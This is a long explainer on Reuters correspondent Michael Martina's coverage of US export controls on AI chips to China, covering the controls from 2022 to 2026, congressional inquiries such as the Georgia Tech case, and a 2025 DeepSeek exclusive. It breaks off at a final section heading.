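# Michael Martina's Reuters reporting on US chip export controls and China

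## Martina's career and the chip controls behind the stories

Michael Martina is a correspondent for the news agency Reuters. He reported from Beijing in the 2010s and now covers US-China relations from Washington. Some of that coverage is about computer chips. Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls, which are rules that bar or limit the sale of goods and technology abroad, to keep the most powerful of these chips from China. The policy has changed direction several times, and much of the argument over it takes place through letters, leaks and hearings in Washington.

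### From Beijing to Washington

*Michael Martina*, the index of the correspondent's stories in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, begins on 13 January 2011 with a report on China's reluctance to let its ambassador tour Iran's nuclear sites. Of two stories from the same week in April 2012, one explained the difficulty that Sudan's split had created for China, a big buyer of Sudanese oil. The other, written with Chris Buckley, reported that the activist Chen Guangcheng had escaped house arrest and was under US protection in Beijing. The index also includes stories about Dennis Rodman's return from North Korea and a lunar new year with fewer firecrackers. This is general foreign correspondence, not technology reporting.

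By late 2024 Martina was writing mostly about American policy. The Japan Times page *Michael Martina* lists twenty stories between September 2024 and June 2025, some of them joint work. They cover arms sales to Taiwan, the nomination of Tulsi Gabbard as intelligence chief, sanctions on Chinese and Hong Kong officials, tariffs, and a fair amount that has little to do with China, such as Israel's strikes on Iran. Only three bear directly on keeping advanced technology from China. The first reported that Georgia Tech had ended its partnerships in China after lawmakers asked about its semiconductor research there. The second reported that the Defense Department had put Tencent and CATL on its annual list of companies it says work with China's military. The third was the June 2025 story on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The newspaper chooses which agency stories to run, so the proportion across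 all of Martina's work may differ. Still, Martina writes about chips as part of covering China policy, not as a specialty.

The same is true of the more recent *US wants stable relations with China but does not trust it* (Martina and Alper, 2026), which covered a congressional hearing on 24 February. At the hearing, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described the administration's attitude to Beijing in roughly the words of the headline.

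### Who gets the credit for an agency story

Reuters sells its stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, where many readers find them. The byline at the top names the main authors, and a credit line at the foot may name more people. For instance, a Reuters story by Lv and Goh on Chinese export controls ends by crediting the two reporters in Beijing and Shanghai, five contributors in five cities and an editor. A correspondent can therefore work on a story without appearing in its byline. Martina and Alexandra Alper appear only at the foot of the Helberg story as published by the Indian site ThePrint.

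Clients also cut the reporters' names altogether. Hong Kong's South China Morning Post ran Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* with only the agency's name in the byline. The wording also varies between copies of the report. In the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the government acted after an unsigned paper about a loophole circulated in Washington. The copy in Hong Kong's The Standard, *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, leaves out the paper at that point and moves on to how many chips got through. Agencies revise a story during the day and clients trim it to fit, so two readers of the same Reuters story may have seen rather different texts.

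Reuters labels a story "exclusive" when no other outlet has yet reported its main facts. The evidence for an exclusive can be of any kind. The January 2026 exclusive *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026) rested on a congressman's letter describing Nvidia's records. When a competitor reports a story first, Reuters acknowledges it. *US prepared to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China* (Nellis, Freifeld and Martina, 2025) reported the Commerce Department's plan on 8 December 2025, citing one "person familiar with the matter", and noted that the news site Semafor had broken the story.

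Reuters reporters work under the Trust Principles, which the agency adopted in 1941 and which commit it to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. In news stories, reporters apply these principles mostly by attributing disputed claims to the people who made them and not taking sides. A quotation from a China hawk, meaning someone who wants a tougher policy towards Beijing, is therefore not evidence of what Martina thinks or that the hawk is right.

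### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, also lists chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. The controls were meant to stop China from buying the best chips or getting the machines to make its own.

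The chip limit had a gap because a chip needed a licence only if it was fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its leading chip, the H100, and sold the modified version in China as the H800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with new rules on 17 October 2023, which took effect a month later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities". The rules dropped the data-exchange test and made total processing performance (TPP) the main measure. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, above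 the main threshold of 4,800. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, so the new rules covered it too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended controls on chip sales from China and some other countries to nearly the whole world. Its AI diffusion rule set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. For the first time, it also put controls on the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain in *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took a year and a half, and the old rule remained in the regulations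 in the meantime.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of those licences, S&P Global reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, protested against the reversal.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, Semafor). According to Nellis and colleagues, administration officials regarded this as a compromise because Trump was still refusing to allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips there. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Measured by TPP, the compromise was generous, since the H200's TPP is more than six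 times the H20's.

Until 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security started from a presumption that it would deny licences to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments of each chip to China and Macau, set at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen for unauthorised remote users.

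It is hard to say how many chips this let through. In July 2026 Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal". Four months later a House committee said the government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The two statements do not contradict each other, because Kessler was describing deliveries up to July, while the committee was counting approvals, which a company can hold without using.

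The next two steps concerned chips that never entered China. On Sunday, 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department posted guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for any company headquartered in China, even if the subsidiary receiving the chips was elsewhere. The department had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought this had allowed overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips without a licence, and that they had "very likely" done so at scale, The Standard reported. One anonymous industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

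Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, for example by training models over the internet on chips owned by a firm in Malaysia. The rule of 16 November 2026 targeted this arrangement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s, which is small by the standards of frontier AI. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings.

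Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts US companies operating there. It also exempts the systems that online retailers and social media companies use. The rule finally repealed most of the diffusion rule, though Morrison Foerster point out that a few provisions survive.

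The Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for export controls, but oddly, its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), another Reuters story that ran without a byline, reports that three days earlier Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had disclosed that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible chip diversion, and that Commerce had not gone along. When departments disagree this openly, an anonymous "US official" may be speaking for one side of the dispute.

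### The chip beat at Reuters

Most of Reuters' chip-control coverage has come from Martina's colleagues. Stephen Nellis wrote the September 2023 report on the Chinese phone maker Huawei and chipmaker SMIC, both central to the dispute. He and Karen Freifeld wrote the April 2025 report on the H20 restriction. Nellis often writes from San Francisco, near the US chip companies. In December 2025 he, rather than a Washington reporter, covered Moolenaar's demand that the Commerce Department explain the H200 decision. Freifeld has repeatedly covered licences and the officials who grant them.

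Alper has reported on attempts to control AI models as well as chips. In May 2024 a Reuters exclusive reported that the Commerce Department was considering limits on exports of the most advanced proprietary models, whose makers keep their workings secret. The same month Alper reported on a bipartisan House bill to make such limits easier to impose. Eight months later the diffusion rule partly introduced such limits through controls on model weights, which the November 2026 rule removed.

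In May 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced another proposal, the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would require exported AI chips to carry a means of verifying their location. A location check would reveal whether a chip sold to a buyer in one country had been smuggled to another, at least if nobody had tampered with the chip. Reuters' reports on the bill, the May 2024 exclusive and the stories on the diffusion rule should not be attributed to Martina without a credit line naming him.

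The reporters divide the work loosely. Nellis, Freifeld and Martina share the byline on Reuters' December 2025 H200 story, which relies on a single unnamed source, and readers cannot tell which of the three spoke to that source.

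## Stories built on government documents and congressional inquiries

Some of Martina's stories rest on documents that anyone can look up, such as a Treasury rule or a letter from members of Congress. These stories are easier to check than the H200 story, which relies on a single unnamed source. But a document proves only what an official body said or did. If the Pentagon publishes a list of companies that it says help China's army, the list proves that the Pentagon made the accusation, but it takes other evidence to show that the accusation is true.

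### The limits on American investment

On 28 October 2024, the Biden administration announced it was finalising rules to limit American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. In *US finalizes rules to curb AI investments in China, impose other restrictions*, Shepardson, Martina and Hunnicutt (2024) traced the rules to an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025, and a new Treasury office oversees them.

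Export controls cover products, such as Nvidia chips, while the investment rules cover money and the people who come with it. An American fund that buys a stake in a Chinese chip designer exports nothing, so an export control would not normally stop the deal, but the Chinese company still gets capital and often advice and introductions. Paul Rosen, a senior Treasury official, said the government was also concerned about these "intangible benefits", including access to "investment and talent networks".

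The Treasury prohibits some investments and requires investors to notify it of others, according to *Treasury Finalizes Outbound Investment Regime*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. The Treasury does not run a licensing system like Commerce's. According to another law firm, Pillsbury, the rules also cover joint ventures and greenfield projects, which a company builds from scratch. Americans in executive or director roles may not knowingly direct certain activities unless they recuse themselves from the transaction.

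There is a large exception for publicly traded securities, so an American fund can generally still buy shares in a Chinese chip company on a stock exchange. Officials noted that an earlier order already barred trading in the securities of certain designated companies. But Shepardson and colleagues also reported that the House Select Committee on China had criticised big American index providers for steering billions of dollars into companies that the US believes help China's military. This was the story's most useful addition to the Treasury's announcement, because it showed readers where money could still flow.

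Otherwise the story stays close to the government's account. It quotes only the Treasury and Rosen, and includes no response from investors or Chinese companies. The basic facts are not in doubt, since Wiseman (2024), in *Treasury issues rule to block US investors from helping China*, reported the same rule and executive order for the Associated Press that day. According to his biography in Reuters' Japanese version, Martina and Hunnicutt's *米政府、中国へのAI投資制限へ 新規則策定で最終調整* (2024), Martina was on the Reuters team that won the 2025 Pulitzer Prize for investigative reporting for its work on fentanyl supply chains. The investment story is a more routine same-day report of an announcement.

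### The Pentagon list of January 2025

US law requires the Defense Department to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year. The edition released on 6 January 2025 had 134 names. *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms* (Martina, Shepardson and Freifeld, 2025) led with two additions: Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries. Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was probably the more important addition for chip policy, since AI processors need a lot of memory, but the story mentions it only in passing.

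This list is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List and has a much smaller direct legal effect. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *DOD's Expanding List of Chinese Military Companies* (2025) that American businesses can still deal with a listed company. Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* (2025) calls it primarily a "name and shame" list. It has side effects for firms that sell to the Pentagon, institutions that receive Pentagon funding for basic research, and lobbying firms. The lawyers also expected Congress to attach more restrictions to it.

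Tencent made a similar point in its own defence, telling the Hong Kong stock exchange that the listing concerned only US defence procurement and did not affect its business, as ABC News' *Chinese tech companies Tencent, CATL and others protest US listings* reports. Its shares still fell 7.3% the next day, erasing about $35 billion in market value. Investors may have been worried about what would follow. An earlier version of the Reuters story, published in The Standard as *US adds Tencent, CATL to list of Chinese firms*, quotes the investment bank Jefferies as saying the worst possible consequence was a US investment ban, which was "all up to Trump and his team". The later version drops that line and adds the view of a Morningstar analyst, who thought Tencent had a good chance of getting off the list through the courts.

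Both companies called their listing a mistake. CATL said it was not engaged in any military-related activities. Tencent worded its denial more carefully, saying it was "neither a Chinese military company nor a military-civil fusion contributor". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces. The US law covers companies that contribute to it, so a company could qualify without making weapons. The Pentagon's public notice names the companies but does not give the evidence against them, so readers could not judge from it who was right. Martina and colleagues could not settle the matter either, and they reported both the accusation and the denials.

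The story's outside comments also need careful reading. Craig Singleton, who called it "reckless" for American firms to do business with a growing number of Chinese corporations, works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank. The other two comments came from financial analysts, who focused on what the listing would cost shareholders.

In a follow-up story, *How Washington's tag on China's CATL could affect Tesla*, Martina and Kirkham reported that CATL was a major battery supplier to Tesla's Shanghai factory, the carmaker's largest. This put Elon Musk, who was about to take a role in the Trump administration, in an awkward position.

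Removal from the Pentagon's list does not necessarily clear a company. The Pentagon removed six names in January 2025, including the AI firm Megvii, saying that they no longer met the requirements for listing. But companies sometimes come off only because they have stopped operating in the US or changed their names, according to Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants*, a report on the June 2026 update. That update added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and Tencent remained on the list.

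### What the House Select Committee on China can do

The House of Representatives created the Select Committee in 2023 to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It can hold hearings, demand documents, issue subpoenas and publish reports, but it cannot write export rules, decide on licences or, unlike a standing committee, send a bill to the full House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles chip-export bills. In January 2026 it voted 42–2 to advance one by its chairman, Brian Mast, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports.

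The House Select Committee on the CCP has to persuade others to act. All nine recommendations in its report on chipmaking machines, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, need somebody else to carry them out. Much of the committee's influence comes from publicity, and its targets often cooperate before it compels them. In November 2026, Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, voluntarily agreed to transcribed interviews with the committee and two other House committees, according to the Select Committee's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

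The committee typically posts a letter with a press release, and reporters work from both. It later collects the coverage. Its July 2025 round-up, *ICYMI*, lists headlines about its chairman's letters alongside other news on China. A reader who sees the same claim in a letter, a news story and a committee statement may think three sources have confirmed it, when the story and the statement may both be based on the letter.

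### Georgia Tech

The Georgia Tech case followed this process and is the clearest example of the committee getting a result. In January 2024 the university announced that its researchers in Atlanta and at a research centre in Tianjin had made the world's first functional semiconductor from graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and said the work could lead to faster computing. But the Commerce Department had put Tianjin University on the Entity List in 2020, over trade secret theft and research collaboration to advance China's military.

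On 9 May 2024 Moolenaar and two other Republicans, Representative Virginia Foxx and Senator Roger Wicker, wrote to the university's president. Their letter, which the House Education and the Workforce Committee (2024) published, says that the collaboration dated back to at least 2013 and had continued after the listing, and that a Georgia Tech institute funded by the Defense Department supported the graphene research. The accompanying announcement by the House Select Committee on the CCP adds that Georgia Tech had accepted millions of dollars from China for the partnership and appeared not to have reported other Chinese funding. The Atlanta station WSB-TV repeated the announcement's funding allegations.

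In the letter's passage on the Entity List, the lawmakers wrote that Georgia Tech could no longer export sensitive technology to Tianjin, but had still worked with Tianjin on developing such technology. That passage does not accuse the university of an illegal export. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to an organisation but does not forbid all joint research, and export controls generally do not apply to results that scientists publish openly. The military danger was also partly a forecast, as the lawmakers wrote that the semiconductor "may have applications" in quantum computing, which could in turn power autonomous weapons.

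Four months later, on 6 September 2024, Martina's *Georgia Tech to end China partnerships following concerns over military ties* reported that Georgia Tech would end its partnerships in Tianjin and Shenzhen, where it ran a joint institute with Tianjin University. Abbigail Tumpey, a spokesperson, said Tianjin University had had "ample time to correct the situation" but remained on the Entity List, which made the partnership "no longer tenable". About 300 students in Shenzhen would be able to finish their degrees.

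In Martina's story, the Georgia Tech scientist who had led the project said that all the results were public and that the collaboration had passed extensive legal reviews. China's embassy said that treating normal academic exchange as a security threat was an "unwarranted smear campaign". Martina also mentioned the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage that the Biden administration had ended. Critics had said that it encouraged racial profiling and discouraged research.

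Tumpey said that Georgia Tech had been reassessing its position in China since the 2020 listing. Foxx told Martina that the withdrawal "shouldn't have taken a congressional investigation". The timing favours Foxx's account, since the partnership lasted almost four years after the listing but only four months after the letter. But Georgia Tech depends on Defense Department money, so it had good reason to drop a partner that lawmakers disliked, whatever it thought of their evidence. Its withdrawal therefore does not show that the research helped China's military.

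On 10 September the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) published a statement in which Moolenaar commended the decision. The statement cites Reuters as evidence that the announcement followed the committee's own investigation, which it dates to "earlier this summer" although the letter went out in May. Reuters is a good source for the university's decision, but it had not independently confirmed the committee's claims about the military.

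An article in The Free Press presents the letter as a hawkish reaction to a technological breakthrough, and argues that such policies have cost American chip firms tens of billions of dollars while spurring Chinese firms to advance. Congress remained interested in Georgia Tech after the university left the partnership. Georgia Tech was one of nine universities that received a later letter about foreign gifts and research ties, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Cassidy, Walberg, and Banks Sound Alarm on Chinese Communist Party*.

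### Later inquiries and the 879,868 chips

Martina continued to write about Congress and China, including a February 2025 story, listed in The Japan Times, about lawmakers who feared that Beijing would use Musk to influence Trump. But Stephen Nellis has the byline on Reuters' main stories about the Select Committee's chip inquiries. *US lawmakers call for broader bans on chipmaking tool sales to China* (Nellis, 2025) covered the committee's finding that Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in a year. Nellis also wrote the January 2026 story on the committee's Nvidia and DeepSeek letter. The committee took up smuggling in 2026. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes an alleged smuggler removing serial-number labels from servers with a hair dryer and sticking them on fake boxes.

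The Deccan Chronicle's copy of Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) credits only the agency, so there is no basis for attributing the story to Martina. The figure came from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, not the Select Committee. Foreign Affairs could get it because, according to the Office of Rep. Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, the Commerce Department must by law give licensing information to the chair or senior minority member of the "appropriate committee" on request. The committee then voted to publish the records.

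The stories built on government documents and congressional inquiries are unusually detailed. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, so the department approved about a quarter. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and BYD's 4,000. Tencent had been on the Pentagon list since January 2025, so its licences show how little the list restricts other departments.

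Former official Chris McGuire called it "astonishing" that companies designated as Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the chips. The four companies' approvals add up to 31% of the total, but the Pentagon designated three of them, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, only in June 2026, after the period the records cover. The fourth, Tencent, accounts for 17% of the total.

McGuire also spoke of chips "sent" to China, but in the records they were "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. Some shipped later. Nvidia said it had made "limited shipments" and had since stopped. It reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China.

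More seriously, Mast alleged that two companies in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were fake and suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. That supports the suspicion, but the licence records cannot show whether either company smuggled chips. Mast also left open whether the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved the sales to them.

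## An anonymous official's account of DeepSeek, June 2025

On 23 June 2025 Reuters published the most prominent AI story under Martina's byline. In it, a senior State Department official accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of helping China's military and trying to get around US chip controls. The official spoke on condition of anonymity, and the story was not based on a letter or public notice. The exclusive was the first report of the US government's assessment of the company.

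Martina and Nellis (2025) share the byline of *DeepSeek aids China's military, evades export ban* in the copy that the Bangkok Post printed the next day. A Hoover Institution reading list that also includes Bloomberg's *China on Cusp of Seeing Over 100 DeepSeeks, Ex-Top Official Says* (2025) credits Martina alone.

### Why DeepSeek mattered

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Six months earlier, few people in the West outside the field had heard of the company. DeepSeek said R1 and V3, the model it was built on, were on a par with the best from OpenAI and Meta, and that it had spent only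 $5.58 million on computing.

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of about $5.6 million by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only V3's final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Martina and Nellis reported doubts from experts who thought the true cost was probably much higher.

Which chips DeepSeek used mattered as much as the cost. If it had matched American companies using H800s, the less powerful chips Nvidia made for China, the export controls were not holding China back much. If it had secretly used banned H100s, the controls perhaps needed better enforcement. The official's account supported the second explanation, which is also more comfortable for a government that relies on export controls.

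Pakistan Today's copy of the story, *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*, says the allegations reflect a "growing conviction" in Washington that DeepSeek's abilities "may have been exaggerated and relied heavily on U.S. technology". NDTV's copy, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, has "growing skepticism" instead, which, taken literally, reverses the meaning.

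### The claims one by one

All six allegations in the story come from the State Department official, and three other anonymous sources partly support the one about H100s.

| Allegation | Support in the story | Replies and checks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek willingly helps China's military and intelligence services | The official's word and the procurement records below | China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond |
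| DeepSeek shares user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus | A Chinese law on handing over data, and US lawmakers' earlier claims about China Mobile | DeepSeek did not respond to questions about privacy |
| Procurement records of the military and its suppliers mention DeepSeek more than 150 times | The official's count | Reuters could not independently verify the data |
| DeepSeek has access to "large volumes" of H100s | Three other sources said it had H100s bought after the ban | Nvidia said DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s; Reuters could not verify the number of H100s |
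| DeepSeek sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls | The official's word, with no company named | DeepSeek did not respond |
| DeepSeek is seeking remote access to US chips in Southeast Asian data centres | The official's word | The story notes that such access was generally legal |

The military allegation depends on what counts as help. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a Chinese military institute can download one and run it without the company's involvement. The official anticipated this objection, saying that the effort "goes above and beyond open-source access". But 150 mentions in procurement records cannot show that, because a military unit may ask for a system built on DeepSeek and buy it from another contractor. The official also claimed that DeepSeek had provided technology services to military research institutions, which would amount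 to direct help if true, but did not name any of the institutions.

The military's use of the models was also already public. In March 2025, the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) had described the People's Liberation Army's "open use of DeepSeek". It contrasted this with the Communist Party's earlier attempt to censor reports that the army had used Ernie, another civilian model. So the new information in the Reuters exclusive was that a US official believed DeepSeek was deliberately helping the military.

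The claim about user data has the least support of the six. Chinese law requires companies operating in China to give the government data when it asks, but that does not show that DeepSeek had done so. The lawmakers had inferred from the company's privacy disclosures that American users' data travelled through "backend infrastructure" connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. Sending data through that infrastructure is not the same as giving it to the security services. The allegation also concerns people who use DeepSeek's own service. The Pakistan Today copy notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offered DeepSeek to their customers, and a model running on an American company's servers does not have to send anything to China.

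### Did DeepSeek evade the controls?

Reuters' headline was "DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says". In the article, the official said only that DeepSeek "sought to use shell companies" to evade the controls, and declined to say whether it had succeeded. "Tried to evade" would have matched the official's account. The Bangkok Post shortened the headline to "evades export ban", which also implies that DeepSeek succeeded.

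The official's other claims give the headline some support. The official said that DeepSeek was using workarounds to get advanced American chips and had access to large volumes of H100s, which the US had restricted since 2022. That access may not mean a workaround succeeded, because "access" can include renting chips abroad, which was mostly legal.

The three other sources were more definite, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s and had obtained them after the ban. DeepSeek did not exist in 2022, so it could not have bought any before the restrictions. If the three were right, someone very probably broke US export rules to get those chips to China.

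That closes much, but not all, of the gap between the headline and the text. A smuggler or reseller could have brought the chips into China and sold them to DeepSeek there without a shell company. Reuters described the three only as "familiar with the matter", so readers cannot tell whether they worked in government or in the chip trade, or whether they all relied on the same information.

The three sources also said the number of chips was far smaller than 50,000, the figure the chief executive of another AI startup had given in a CNBC interview that January. This is compatible with the official's "large volumes". For example, 5,000 chips would be far fewer than 50,000 but still a lot of computing power for DeepSeek, which trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

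Nvidia disagreed with all four sources. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman said. Nvidia had an interest in that answer, and a seller's records may not show what a customer later bought through middlemen. But DeepSeek did have lawful hardware. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that finances it, bought 10,000 Nvidia processors in 2021, before the restrictions, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. The quality of DeepSeek's models is therefore not in itself evidence of smuggling.

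### Renting chips abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations covered the movement of goods, software and technology. When an engineer in Hangzhou trains a model on a server in Malaysia, the engineer receives the finished model but the chip stays in Malaysia.

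Martina and Nellis wrote that remote use could still be illegal if the Chinese company was on a US trade blacklist, or if the chip exporter knew that the company was using the chips to help develop weapons of mass destruction. US officials had not blacklisted DeepSeek at that point or alleged that Nvidia knew of any work by DeepSeek for the Chinese military.

The story left out a third exception, which was more relevant to DeepSeek. On 13 May 2025, six weeks before the exclusive, BIS (2025) had issued a policy statement warning that training AI models on advanced chips could serve "military-intelligence" purposes in China as well as weapons of mass destruction. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* explains that an exporter might need a licence even to supply a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew a model was meant for such a use. The official accused DeepSeek of supporting China's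 military and intelligence operations. If that was true and a chip supplier knew it, renting to DeepSeek might have been legally riskier than the story suggested. However, military intelligence is narrower than military use in general, and the official did not describe any particular project.

Buying chips through a shell company is legally different from renting them. BIS (2026) maintained in its May 2026 guidance that the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent predated the AI diffusion rule and had never lapsed. On that reading, a Malaysian subsidiary openly owned by DeepSeek would have needed a licence in June 2025, as would DeepSeek itself, so a shell company would have helped only by hiding who owned it.

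The government has since restricted large-scale renting with its November 2026 rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The exporter or the data centre must get the licence, rather than the Chinese customer. Data centres already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it, so smaller rentals can continue.

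The rule's effect on past deals is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes its assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements as "significant but contestable". Lawyers may still dispute deals that looked lawful when the exclusive appeared.

### Later evidence on the military claims

The claim about procurement records has gained the most support. In an October 2025 study for the Jamestown Foundation, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) used procurement documents to show that the Chinese military was adopting DeepSeek. They also found military experts proposing to build it into the whole chain from surveillance to command. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a tender for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda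 systems. These findings make the official's figure of 150 mentions easy to believe.

Reuters also examined Chinese research papers, tenders and patents later in 2025. NDTV's copy of the resulting report, *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, cites Jamestown's finding that notices involving DeepSeek had accelerated through the year. Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built, and a tender does not show what the buyer received. The documents also showed the army and its affiliates using and seeking Nvidia chips, including restricted models. According to The Jerusalem Post's copy, Reuters could not determine whether they had stockpiled those chips before the restrictions.

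In the same report, as NDTV published it, a State Department spokesperson repeated almost word for word the anonymous official's June accusation that DeepSeek was willingly helping the Chinese military and intelligence services. The accusation was now on the record and clearly more than one official's opinion, but it was not new evidence, because it came from the same department. The tenders are not evidence of willing help either, since they show demand for DeepSeek's models but not what the company did to meet it.

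In a January 2026 letter, which Nellis reported for Reuters, Moolenaar told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. The committee had obtained records from Nvidia covering 2024. In one, Nvidia credited R1's performance to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Nvidia had also proposed offering DeepSeek as a product for businesses to run on Nvidia hardware.

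Moolenaar wrote that there had been no public sign of military use at the time, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". He did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the Chinese military. The LexisNexis copy of Nellis's story then says that Reuters had reported the year before that "U.S. officials" believed DeepSeek was aiding the military. That sentence seems to refer to the exclusive and its one anonymous official, though a reader could mistake it for new corroboration of the letter.

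The letter strengthens Nvidia's side of the argument about chips. The records concern H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until 2023. This fits Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek had acquired its chips lawfully, but DeepSeek could have trained R1 on H800s and also owned some H100s.

### Later evidence on the chips

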